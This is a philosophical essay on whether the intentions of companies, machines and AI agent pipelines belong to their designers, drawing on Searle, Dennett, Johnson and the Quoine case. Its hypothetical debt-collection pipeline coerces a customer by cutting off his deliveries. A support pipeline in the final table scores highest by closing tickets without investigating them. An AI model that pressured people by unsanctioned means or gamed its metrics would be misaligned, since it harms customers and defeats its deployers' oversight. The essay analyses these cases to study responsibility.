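Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been thinking about United Food Corp.'s employees. The researchers consider this less likely because the statements didn't mention employees, and because Adam Waytz and Liane Young had found in 2012 that the more people see a group as having a mind, the less they see its members as having minds. If people usually think this way, someone who blames "the bank" may forget to ask what its risk director knew.

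Even a much larger study could not show that companies have intentions, because it would only tell us how people think about companies. People used to say that nature abhorred a vacuum, and scanning their brains would not have shown that nature abhorred anything. The same brain areas become active when people think about other non-human things that seem to behave like humans. Velasquez can accept every result in the two experiments, since he never denied that we naturally treat companies as if they had minds.

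Defenders of corporate intention can't rely on ordinary usage either. People say that the market thinks bank shares are overpriced, and they talk about companies in much the same way. Pettit treats the remark about the market as a figure of speech, because a market has no decision-making structure for forming a view and acting on it. Some of his opponents say that a company is likewise only a web of contracts between people. He replies that animals can act even though they consist of cells, as trees do. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it depends on what companies can do rather than how people talk about them.

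## Whether a built-in purpose remains the designer's

A purpose can come from a designer without remaining the designer's. If a man plants a thorny hedge to keep out his neighbour's dog, then sells the house and moves abroad, the hedge still keeps the dog out, but he may no longer care whether it does. Danley's comparison of companies to machines relies on a thought that assumes otherwise, namely that companies' purposes are only borrowed. Pettit's robot stands bottles up because an engineer built it to do that, and a bank limits its defaults because somebody once wanted it to. Someone could think this and still accept everything Pettit says about what companies can do.

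### Derived and original intention

The usual defence of the step from past to present starts from John Searle's distinction between two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. Beliefs and desires have this property, as do intentions to act. A thought about rain is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it, but the word "rain" is about rain only because people use it that way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thinks that language has derived intentionality, which rests on the more basic, intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. Other philosophers call the basic kind "original".

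Searle similarly holds that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. We can apply the distinction to purposes too. A derived intention is a purpose or meaning that a thing has only because someone with a mind gave it, while an original intention doesn't depend on anyone else's in this way.

If a company's intentions are all derived, they might belong to whoever they derive from. Searle's own examples suggest that this won't usually be the people who run the decision structure. He imagines sitting inside a robot, receiving symbols he can't read and using a rule book to choose which symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols come from the robot's camera and the outgoing ones move its arms and legs. He follows every rule correctly, but he doesn't intend to move the robot's arm. Unlike Searle in the robot, the clerk who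 refuses the baker a loan can read the letter he sends, but he doesn't share the purpose of the rule he follows.

That leaves the designers. But an intention can be derived from someone who no longer has it. Suppose a man puts walnuts on a shopping list and then remembers that his guest is allergic to them. He decides not to buy any but forgets to cross them off, and his son takes the list to the shop and buys walnuts. The list got its purpose from the father, and nobody would have bought walnuts if he hadn't written it. But by the time his son reached the shop, the father no longer intended anyone to buy them.

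### Dennett's robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the idea that people have original intentions and machines don't. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after the capsule. She could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So she builds a giant robot that can carry the capsule, look for energy and get out of danger.

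The robot has to make its own plans, since she will be unconscious. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may need to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It may spend a century on a project that does her no good. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting her and serve some other cause.

Someone who shares Searle's view would say that the robot only behaves as if it were planning, and that its only purposes are those it gets from its owner. Dennett replies that if the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve its owner, then ours are derived too, because we exist to preserve our genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as machines for doing this. Dennett adds that we can ignore that goal and find others, and that the robot may do the same.

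This comparison is a problem for the reduction even if Dennett is wrong about machines. If derived purposes always belong to their source, and human purposes are derived, then a founder's intention to limit defaults belongs to natural selection or to her genes, not to her. Anyone who traces corporate intentions back to designers needs the tracing to stop at a person.

The obvious reply is that it does stop there, because natural selection intends nothing. The robot's owner wanted to survive and made a plan, but no one planned us. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, accepts that natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no prior plan, and says that most biologists would be scandalized to hear of "the intentionality of natural selection". But he doesn't think this refutes Dennett, who needs to claim only that selection explains our purposes the way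 a programmer's design explains a computer's.

Nanay doubts that it does, for two reasons. One comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has a useful trait that first appeared in its mother through a mutation, and that its uncle died because he lacked it. The mutation and inheritance explain why the animal has the trait, but the uncle's death doesn't, since the animal would have had the trait anyway. Nanay admits that this argument is controversial, and that selection might still explain why a trait is common even if it can't explain why one animal has it.

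His other reason concerns function. If someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. With a heart, selection acted on the hearts of earlier animals, so we first have to say what makes this heart the same kind of thing as theirs. We can't say that they have the same function, because function is what we are trying to explain. We can't appeal to shape, since a malformed heart is still a heart, or to common descent, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian and a wing isn't a foreleg. Nanay concludes that computers' purposes are derived in a sense in which ours are not. If he is right, though, the same difficulty faces anyone who says that hearts are for pumping blood because selection favoured hearts that did, which is a much more popular view than Dennett's.

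Even if we accept the reply and agree that only the robot has a designer with a purpose, it doesn't follow that all the robot's purposes are hers. Nanay points out that an outside cause can help explain a feature without making it derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but its colour isn't derived from that. He also distinguishes what a thing is for from what it does, and claims only that design fixes what it is for. The owner's plan may determine that the robot is for protecting her without making its alliance with another robot in 2190 something she intended.

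To find out whether a purpose still belongs to a designer, we need to ask about more than its origin:

- Did the designer foresee this result?
- Does the purpose survive the designer's death or change of mind?
- Who can still revise the structure?
- By whose standard does a result count as a malfunction?

### Foresight and blanket intentions

Designers can rarely foresee every decision that their procedures will produce, and often they don't try. Suppose a head teacher has ninety applicants for thirty places at her school and decides to draw lots. She has a blanket intention: she intends whatever the procedure yields to be done. The draw gives a place to Omar but not to Lucy. The head didn't foresee this, and she had no intention of preferring Omar to Lucy. But she can't say that she never meant Omar to have a place, because she meant every winner to have one and knew that he might win. Her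 blanket intention is enough to say that she intended him to have it as a winner of the draw.

Suppose the software she used for the draw dropped any surname with an apostrophe, so the O'Briens and O'Connors had no chance. The procedure produced this result just as it produced Omar's place. But she didn't intend to keep out children with Irish names, because she meant to give every applicant an equal chance. Her blanket intention covered any list of thirty that a fair draw might produce, but not everything the software might do.

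So a blanket intention is enough if the result is of the kind the designer meant the procedure to produce and we describe it without adding an aim she didn't have. The second condition applies Davidson's point about Hamlet. She intentionally gave a place to the winner, who was Omar, but she didn't intentionally give a place to a boy whose family needed help, even if Omar's family did.

Foreseeing a result doesn't always mean intending it. If the school secretary had warned the head about the apostrophes and the head had used the software anyway to save time, the head would be to blame for excluding the O'Briens, but she wouldn't have intended to exclude them. She would have intended it if she had chosen the software to keep them out.

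The robot's owner also has a blanket intention that the robot do whatever will keep her alive. If it carries her uphill ahead of a flood in 2250, it does something she intended, although she knew nothing about that flood. If it abandons her to guard another robot's power station, it does something she neither foresaw nor wanted, though her design made it possible. The founders who adopted premise-by-premise voting fall between these cases, since they got the consistency they wanted but had no view about safety equipment.

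### After a change of mind

If a man sets a bomb to go off in a month and dies the next day, the explosion still carries out his intention. Suppose instead that he lives, regrets what he has done and spends the month trying to warn the police. When the bomb goes off, he is responsible for having planted it, but he no longer intends the explosion. The bomb works the same way in both cases because, once he has set the timer, it doesn't depend on what he wants.

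Bhargava and Velasquez give an example of this kind in which a racist programmer writes software for approving mortgages, and its decisions follow a racist pattern. The programmer later sees that his beliefs were wrong and gives them up, but the software goes on making the same decisions.

A defender of the reduction could say that the programmer intended refusals like these, for that reason, and that his intention helped cause them. That is true, and it is a good reason to blame him for writing the software. But his earlier intention doesn't show what anyone is trying to do now. If he rings the bank every week and begs it to stop using the program, it would be very strange to say that today's refusals express his intentions.

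Perhaps the software's decisions express the purpose of someone other than its designer. If the bank's managers know about the pattern and keep the software because they like the results, the purpose is now theirs. If they don't know about it, there may be nobody who has the purpose. A landmine can kill a farmer forty years after the war ended, when no one on either side wants him dead. We can explain his death by what an army once wanted without supposing that the army still wants it or that the mine does.

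### Who can change the structure

Bhargava and Velasquez say that a company, unlike the programmer's software, which can now run without him, always depends on its members. They think that if all the members of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, the group "would not continue its racist behavior" and the members would start to remove any racist policies.

This is plausible if the behaviour depends directly on what people believe. A manager who turns away black applicants because he despises them will presumably stop once he no longer despises them. It is less plausible if the behaviour depends on a rule. Suppose that in 1960 the directors of a building society wanted to keep black families out of a suburb. They stopped lending on houses without garages, because those were the only houses there that most black families could afford. They told their staff that such houses were hard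 to resell. Sixty years later, the current directors and staff have no racist beliefs. They still apply the rule, it still keeps out mainly black families, and everyone thinks it exists because houses without garages are hard to resell.

Giving up racist beliefs won't change this rule, because nobody there connects it with race. For Bhargava and Velasquez's claim to hold, the members must also know what their rules do and be able to change them. Even then, if the rule is in the society's constitution, the directors may have to call a meeting and win a vote, and the refusals may continue until they do. Bhargava and Velasquez say only that the members would "begin" to remove such policies, which allows for delay but doesn't fit well with saying that the behaviour would not continue.

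Software isn't always beyond its designer's reach either. If the reformed programmer still works at the bank, he may be able to rewrite the program in an afternoon, while the building society has to wait for its annual meeting. The deciding factor in both cases is whether someone who can change the structure knows what is wrong with it. Bhargava and Velasquez are right that a company has one advantage here. A clerk who handles every application may notice who keeps getting refused, and he can object or resign. Software won't flag the pattern unless someone has built in a check.

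The power to revise a structure helps to show who is answerable for it now, but someone can have that power without sharing the structure's purpose. The present directors could repeal the garage rule tomorrow. They don't intend to keep black families out, because they don't know that the rule does so, though they may be negligent for never having checked. If they find out and keep the rule for that reason, they adopt the purpose, whatever the directors of 1960 would have thought. The robot's owner, by contrast, may be the only one who still wants the robot to protect her, but she can't change it until she wakes up.

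### Whose malfunction?

The best evidence for the designer's continuing authority is that we often need to know her intentions to tell whether something has gone wrong. A calculator that shows 5 when someone adds 2 and 2 is broken if its maker meant it to add, but works properly if she meant to sell it in a joke shop. Saul Kripke argued that whether a machine ever malfunctions depends on what its designer intended, not just on its physical state. Donaldson similarly judges artifacts by their purposes. Plastic sushi in a restaurant window must look real but must not rot, even though real fish would.

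The designer's purpose doesn't always set the standard for what counts as a mistake. Dennett describes a drinks machine that someone built to accept American quarters. Panama has a coin called the quarter-balboa, and those minted between 1966 and 1984 are so similar to quarters that an ordinary machine can't distinguish them. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts one. Suppose a drinks company in Panama then chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. Now the machine makes a mistake if it accepts an American quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and the designer hasn't changed her mind, but the company's purpose now sets the standard.

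Dennett adds that if the machine had arrived in Panama by accident, the first quarter-balboa it accepted would have meant nothing. The machine gets the new purpose only when someone picks it for the job. The example therefore helps someone who thinks a machine's purposes always belong to a person, but not someone who thinks that person must be the designer.

This is harder to apply to companies, because many people use them at once. Donaldson cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that shareholders care about more than money. Some buy fair-trade coffee and may want the companies they own to act in the same spirit. Donaldson worries that if a company's purpose is whatever its shareholders want, its purposes will be endless. Almost any result would then fail by one shareholder's standard and succeed by another's.

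We can learn more from how people in the company respond to a result. For the directors of 1960, a black family with a mortgage in the suburb would have meant that the garage rule wasn't working. Nobody at the building society today would see that as a problem. But if the staff notice that the rule is turning away families who could easily repay, they may treat that as the mistake and make exceptions. The rule would then have lost its original purpose, even though its wording hadn't changed.

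### When a purpose passes to the structure

A purpose can leave the designer without passing to the structure. It may pass to a new owner, as with the drinks machine, or belong to nobody, as with the landmine. To show that it has passed to the structure, we would need to know that the designer never had this purpose or has given it up, and that no one who now controls the structure has adopted it. The structure would also have to keep adjusting to achieve the purpose in circumstances nobody had planned for, and treat failures to achieve it as errors to correct. The garage rule fails this test because it only repeats what it did in 1960. If builders started putting garages on cheap houses, the rule would stop keeping black families out, and nothing at the building society would change in response.

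A housing association might pass. Suppose its founders wanted cheap flats for dockers and made a rule that any surplus must go into buying more flats. The docks have since closed and the founders have died. The association now reviews its officers each year by how many flats they have added, and a committee sends back any proposal to sell. When prices rise in one town, the officers look for flats in another. When an officer resigns, her successor faces the same review. Each officer privately thinks the association is already too big and buys more flats only to get through the review. The founders wanted growth only for the sake of the dockers, and nobody there wants it now, but the association reliably finds new ways to grow.

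Velasquez would call this an as-if intention. He may be right, but that wouldn't make it the founders' intention or the officers'. Anyone defending the reduction has to find a person who still has the purpose. If the committee chair were keeping the reviews because he enjoyed running a large organization, the growth would be his aim.

It may be impossible to say exactly when a purpose passes from the designer to the thing designed. The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that an engineer could build a machine that acquired original intentions by learning from experience, though it couldn't have any when she finished it. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. The housing association has the same problem, because no meeting ever decided that growth mattered more than dockers. This is a reason to expect unclear cases, but it doesn't show that the purpose must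 still be the founders'.

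## Developers as the intenders of what agent pipelines do

When a company acts, people with plans of their own usually carry out the steps, but in an agent pipeline software carries out most of them. For anyone who thinks the intention behind the result must belong to a person, the obvious candidate is therefore the developer who wrote the pipeline.

### How a pipeline works

Suppose a wholesaler of heating parts uses a pipeline to chase unpaid bills. The pipeline's planner, worker and checker are each an instance of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply). An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has received. All three may be copies of the same model. The pipeline also has tools, which are ordinary programs that read the accounts, send an email or put a customer's deliveries on hold.

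A run goes like this:

1. Someone at the wholesaler types a request, for example to get December's overdue bills paid by the end of January.
2. The developer's code adds the planner's instructions to the request and sends both to the model, which returns a list of tasks.
3. The code sends each task to a worker, with different instructions and a list of tools. The worker can't send an email itself. It returns text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the address and the message.
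4. The code sends this text to the checker with a list of criteria, and the checker returns either "approved" or some corrections.
5. If the code finds the word "approved", it runs the tool, and the email goes out.

This pipeline has both parts of French's CID structure. Its roles correspond to the organizational chart. Its last step applies a recognition rule, because the checker's approval counts as the pipeline's decision only if the code looks for it before running the tool.

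Four parties shape what the pipeline does:

| Party | In the example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | An AI company | How to train the model, which affects how it interprets instructions and what it refuses to do |
| Developer | A software firm | The roles, their instructions, the order of the steps and the tools |
| Deployer | The wholesaler | Whether to use the pipeline, which of its systems to connect, and whether a person reviews the results |
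| User | A credit controller | The particular request and its deadline |

One person can be a pipeline's developer, deployer and user at once, as when a shopkeeper writes a pipeline for her own shop.

Suppose one of the overdue customers is a heating engineer who disputes his bill. The planner's list includes a hold on his deliveries, with the stated reason that customers who need parts every day pay sooner when deliveries stop. The worker names the right tool. The checker approves, because its criteria cover only the amount owed and the tone of the emails. Without parts, the engineer can't mend his customers' boilers, so he pays. If the pipeline has a structure-based intention here, it is to make him pay by stopping his deliveries.

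### The case for the developer

Someone who designs an office decides what its holder is supposed to achieve, whom she reports to and what she may sign. The developer decides the same things for the planner, the worker and the checker. He also has more control over them than a designer of offices has over employees. A new credit controller arrives with her own views about how to treat customers, and she may ignore a rule she thinks is foolish. An instance starts with only its training and the text the code sends it. The developer can run the same case a hundred times before selling the pipeline and rewrite the instructions in an afternoon.

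The reduction also seems easier to defend when there are no human operators. When the executives at Gulf all voted for private reasons, the decision and the reason came from different people. No human operator makes the decision in the pipeline, so a defender of the reduction can attribute both to the developer. He can say that she had the reason, because she gave the planner the goal of recovering as much money as possible within thirty days, and that she made the decision, because she gave the worker a tool for stopping deliveries.

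This is convincing if she expected the pipeline to use the tool to put pressure on people. But suppose she added the tool so that the wholesaler could stop sending parts to customers who had gone bankrupt. She had a blanket intention that the pipeline recover debts by the means she had given it. That intention clearly covers a polite reminder, but it is much less clear that it covers a use of the tool that she never thought of and would have forbidden.

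### Johnson on designers, systems and users

Deborah Johnson, who writes about the ethics of technology, gives the developer view a more careful basis. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers carry their makers' intentions into the world without being moral agents themselves. She starts from the usual conditions for an action:

- An agent has mental states, one of which is an intention to act.
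- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving a hand.
- The mental states cause the outward event.
- The event has an effect.
- The effect is on someone or something that it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers meet all these conditions except the first. They have no mental states, and even if we called some of their states mental, they would still lack an intention to act. She thinks this intention comes from an agent's freedom. Two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman and both see a gun nearby, yet only one forms the intention to shoot her. Some computers are unpredictable, but Johnson says we cannot know whether they are unpredictable in the way that matters.

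Johnson also denies that computers are morally neutral in the way sticks and stones are. Designers make computers "poised to behave in certain ways" in response to certain inputs. A search engine's designer doesn't specify the result of every search but does determine how the engine turns words into results. Johnson calls this the system's intentionality. It comes from the designer and has no effect until a user activates it, so she thinks we should assess the designer, the system and the user.

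Courtenage (2023) takes a similar view of blame in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. He argues that a machine may choose its actions, but that we should excuse it because its designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind its choices. This argument only partly fits the heating pipeline. The developer wrote the goal of recovering money, but the planner's assumption that tradesmen pay when their supplies stop probably came from the model's training. The developer didn't train the model, and the people at the model provider may never have considered that assumption.

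Johnson answers the objection that designers can't foresee what such systems will do. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. The program learns which technique works best on which kind of machine, and after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to. In her view, people who make or use such programs are simply taking a risk.

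The example is easier than most because the designer wants the program to break into computers, and learning only changes how it does so. The hold on the engineer's deliveries may likewise have been just a way to get the money the developer wanted him to pay. But we don't usually think that someone who intends an end intends every means that others find. A landlord who hires a debt collector intends to get his rent. If the collector breaks the tenant's window, the landlord may have been careless in hiring him, but he didn't intend the broken window unless he expected something like it.

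Johnson could agree, since she says that when a landmine kills a child years after a battle, neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child. So when she says that a system has its designer's intentionality, she doesn't mean that the designer intends everything it does. She gives us a good reason to include developers when we ask who should answer for a pipeline, but this claim is weaker than the reduction and applies equally to users.

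Johnson says that when her worm program does its work, the designer, the program and the user act "as one". Bhargava and Velasquez take almost the opposite view, that people who help to create an AI agent do not contribute to performing its acts. Both positions seem too general. If a developer writes an instruction to stop deliveries to anyone who disputes a bill, then she surely stops the engineer's deliveries by means of the pipeline, even if she is asleep at the time. If she writes only that the pipeline should recover debts politely, it is a stretch to say that she and the pipeline acted as one.

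### Trades at 250 times the market price

Courts sometimes need to know what someone had in mind when a program acted. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered thirteen cryptocurrency trades that computers made while everyone involved was away from their screens.

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore, and its own trading program supplied most of the standing offers to buy and sell. B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely by himself. The software calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling the currency Ethereum. He first chose a very high number, then fifty bitcoins per unit, and finally ten, compared with a market price of about 0.04.

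On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which stopped placing new orders. By 19 April there were hardly any orders left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. It charged them about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 units, although one of them had only about 13.5 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

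Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party makes a mistake about a fundamental term and the other party knows about the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known about it and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

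Four of the five judges looked to the programmer. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The majority reasoned that such a program can do only what its programmer has set it to do, so a court should work backwards from the output to the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such mistakes. They would also have counted anything that he, or anyone else running the software, learned before the trades. Otherwise, a trader could discover that his customers were making a mistake and simply let the program keep running.

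The trial judge found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He also found that Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would pay that price and had not considered in detail how that might happen. The majority accepted these findings. They said Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake, so the contracts stood. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. They thought this might have defeated part of Quoine's argument without any inquiry into what Boonen knew.

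Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any human trader who saw these prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 did realize it, since it emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known about the trades as they happened. He would have let Quoine undo them, because they were easy to reverse and no one else's interests prevented it. The majority considered his question artificial, because the traders had chosen to let computers make contracts for them and their agreement did not include a chance to review the results.

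The majority's approach suits B2C2's software because Boonen chose the number ten himself. His reasons explain why the software offered Ethereum at that price, and he clearly intended it to make that offer when it had no other basis for a price. In the agent pipeline, nobody wrote an instruction to stop the deliveries of people who dispute their bills. A court that traced the hold back would find the planner's list, and then a general instruction and a very large amount of training.

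This problem doesn't depend on whether the model is deterministic in the judges' first sense. They also called a program deterministic if it cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions, which is a different property. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on mistakes in contracts that AI systems make, also puts the two ideas together and adds that deterministic programs reach "pre-set conclusions". A developer might get a language model to give the same reply whenever she sends it the same text, but she would still have to run it to find out what that reply was. The programmer's state of mind is informative only if the program's responses reflect choices he made. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer with "a mind of its own".

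### Reading intentions from systems, or doing without them

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant would start with the organization that uses the system. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, Bant (2022) proposes a model of corporate responsibility called systems intentionality, in which a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. Courts have usually looked for a company's state of mind in its directors or other individuals. The High Court of Australia recently adopted Bant's model, according to *Catching corporate fraud*, a page about her research from her own university, the University of Western Australia.

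*Rethinking Public Responsibility* (Bant, 2025) applies the idea to the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. Many of the debts were false. Ministers and senior officials blamed mistakes, ignorance and incompetence, but Bant argues that the scheme shows a culpable state of mind in the organization that goes well beyond those individual failings.

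On this approach, who adopted the heating pipeline matters more than who wrote it. If the wholesaler keeps using it while it stops deliveries to one disputing customer after another, Bant could say that the wholesaler intends to put pressure on such customers, whatever the developer had in mind. The missing criterion in the checker's list might also count, since *Corporate Evil* (2024), a book chapter from Bant's research project, suggests that we may understand gaps in a system as choices.

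This would make it harder for companies to avoid responsibility by blaming their software, but it risks finding intentions where there are only accidents. According to an article on the model from ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, "Systems of conduct are intrinsically purposive" and any claim to the contrary needs close scrutiny. The head teacher's software left out the O'Briens every time she ran it, but excluding them was nobody's purpose, and it seems wrong to call it the school's. If she had learned of the fault and kept using the software for years, it would be more reasonable to suspect a purpose. Even then, a defender of the reduction could say that the purpose was hers rather than the school's.

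The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. They would hold the people who make and use these programs to objective standards, such as the care that a reasonable person would take. The engineer could ask whether a reasonable developer would have provided that tool without a check for disputed bills, and whether a reasonable wholesaler would have let the pipeline use it without review. He wouldn't have to show that anybody meant to stop his deliveries. The developer might well be liable even though she was thinking only of bankrupt customers.

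Some laws do require intention, as fraud law usually does. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) agree that AI systems lack minds in any conventional sense, but they think courts can still speak of intent. They argue that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat a fiction as fact, because they need it to assign blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never been a simple report of someone's mental state. *Quoine* fits this account only partly, because the judges did try to find out what Boonen was thinking.

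Velasquez would call an imputed intention a prescriptive ascription, like the opinions a child gives his toy soldiers. A court may sensibly treat a developer as though she had intended the hold. But then the court's finding can't support the reduction, which requires that she really did intend it.

### When the operators are not people

The clerk who turned down the baker at least intended to send her the letter, but when the worker in the pipeline names the tool for stopping deliveries, it is not obvious that anything intends the hold.

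If Velasquez is right that only conscious minds have intentions, and the instances aren't conscious, then no operator intends to stop the deliveries in order to get the money, which is the pipeline's supposed intention. The only people left are the developer and the others in the table, and none of them knew about the engineer's dispute. On Pettit's looser test, which even his bottle-lifting robot passes, the planner may well have the whole intention. But the planner is not a person, so this would be a very different kind of reduction from Danley's or Velasquez's.

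Under Ludwig's idea of a proxy agent, a loan officer's signature can count as the shareholders' act even if the shareholders know nothing about the loan. The worker falls somewhere between Ludwig's treasurer and his banknote, because it has to do something but perhaps doesn't do it intentionally. We could still agree to count its outputs as the wholesaler's acts, as people already do when they buy things from websites. That would explain how the wholesaler stopped the deliveries, but it wouldn't identify anyone who meant to stop them.

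Bhargava and Velasquez rejected the comparison between AI agents and companies because AI agents aren't made up of other agents and don't act through them. They pointed out that nobody worries about sacrificing the interests of a computer chip to those of the whole machine, because a chip isn't an agent.

The worker in a pipeline is much more like an agent than a chip is. Bhargava and Velasquez informally describe an AI agent as a human-made device that perceives its surroundings and decides for itself what to do there, with some degree of intelligence or rationality. If the whole pipeline fits this description, the planner and the worker probably do too. The planner, for example, receives information about the debts and selects a way of collecting them. If so, the pipeline is an AI agent that consists of other AI agents and acts through them, and the premise is false as they stated it.

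Even if the planner and the worker are copies of one model, the worker doesn't receive everything the planner received, so it may lack information that the planner used. This counts against the objection that the two copies are only one agent. In this respect they are more like twins who grew up together and now work in different departments than like one woman who holds two offices. They may still make the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt the value of using a third copy as a checker.

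Several of Bhargava and Velasquez's arguments survive because they depend on the members being human:

- Punishing a company can hurt its innocent cleaners. If the wholesaler deletes the pipeline, no innocent employee inside it loses her job.
- Philip Pettit argues that holding a company responsible gives its shareholders a reason to keep a closer watch on its managers. The worker won't put pressure on anyone to rewrite the planner's instructions.
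- Blaming a company may allow the people who carried out its act to escape blame. Nobody is worried that the worker will get away with it.

Their argument for excusing the company is different. Like the company, the pipeline got its intention from one of its members, in this case the planner, and its only way to reject that intention was a checker with the wrong criteria. If this excuses the company, it seems to excuse the pipeline too. But some of the company's members are themselves to blame, while hardly anyone thinks we can blame the planner.

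Their objection about members who give orders to themselves is also easier to answer for a pipeline than for a small partnership. The worker receives a list from the planner that it had no part in writing, and its output depends on that list.

So pipelines remove the stated reason for dismissing the comparison with companies, but the comparison's weakest point is that a pipeline can have the same roles as a company but no people filling them. In a company, people at every level might have the intention we are looking for, or might see what is happening and stop it.

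### More than one contributor

The developer is not necessarily the intender just because no operator is. All four parties in the table affected what happened to the engineer. The provider trained a model that was good at finding ways to achieve a goal, and wanted a product useful to everyone. The developer set the goal and supplied the tool. The wholesaler connected its delivery system and decided nobody needed to review the results. The credit controller set a deadline that left little time to settle the dispute. The deliveries might well have continued if any of them had chosen differently, but none of them meant to stop deliveries in order to make the engineer pay.

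The developer's and the wholesaler's aims may also conflict. Suppose the developer earns a percentage of the money the pipeline recovers, while the wholesaler wants both to get its money and to keep its customers. If the engineer pays and then takes his business elsewhere, the pipeline has done what the developer hoped for, but the wholesaler will regard the result as a failure. Johnson's claim that the designer, the system and the user act as one is hard to apply here, because they had no common purpose.

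The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that when people and technology share a task, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for the result. It reports the philosopher Andreas Matthias's view that a "responsibility gap" is growing as computers become more complex and people have less direct control over them. Garrett would warn us not to conclude that there is nobody to trace just because tracing people is difficult. His warning has less force for a pipeline than for AT&T, because a developer can keep a complete record of every instruction and reply. An investigator who reads the whole record and interviews everyone involved may still find no one who intended the hold, and missing records couldn't explain that.

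Most of these complications did not arise on the selling side in *Quoine*, because the inquiry into the seller's knowledge led to Boonen, who wrote the software and was also a director of the company that used it. On the buying side, the customers had borrowed the Ethereum, but Quoine's software placed the orders. The trial judge looked for the buyers' mistake in the minds of the customers, on whose behalf Quoine was buying. Mance thought it odd that the trial had paid so little attention to Quoine, since its computer was programmed to make the trades.

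"The developer" may not be one person either. Suppose the software firm has forty employees. One wrote the planner's instructions. Another added the delivery tool with bankrupt customers in mind. A third had written the checker's criteria the year before, when the pipeline could only send emails. Each did a sensible job, and none intended the pipeline to pressure anyone by stopping deliveries. If we say the firm intended it, we ascribe to the firm an intention that none of its people had, which the reduction rules out.

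In some pipelines, even the division of roles is hard to credit to the developer. Her code may let the planner create new workers during a run and write their instructions. She has then decided that there will be workers, but not what each one is for. A founder who lets her managers create new posts is in a similar position, except that the managers are people we can ask what they had in mind.

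## Evidence on whose aims agent pipelines carry out

Records and interviews might show that nobody meant to stop the heating engineer's deliveries, but they wouldn't show whether the pipeline was aiming at anything. To find that out, we need a test of intention that applies to both people and software and doesn't require us to settle first whether software has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one based on why an agent chose one action rather than another.

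### A test for intention

Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so on this view she intends to make them grow. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that some other action also caused that outcome would make the other action "just as good for the agent". As an inequality:

value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative, if the alternative also produced the outcome

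The values are what the agent expects to gain, given its own beliefs. Sometimes no single outcome is enough. Someone may give to charity to help, to look generous and to pay less tax, but she would keep her money if she could have only one of these. So the definition lets a set of outcomes satisfy the inequality together, as long as no smaller set does. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive.

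The test separates aims from known side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. Lawyers sometimes count almost certain side effects as intended too, but Ward and colleagues exclude that wider sense.

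Suppose a phone company's support pipeline scores 1 point for each ticket it closes and loses 0.3 points whenever it investigates one. Assume investigating always solves the customer's problem, and the pipeline does whatever scores highest.

| Option | Score | If the ticket were sure to close | If investigating were free | If the problem were sure to stay unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close it without investigating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
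| Investigate, then close it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

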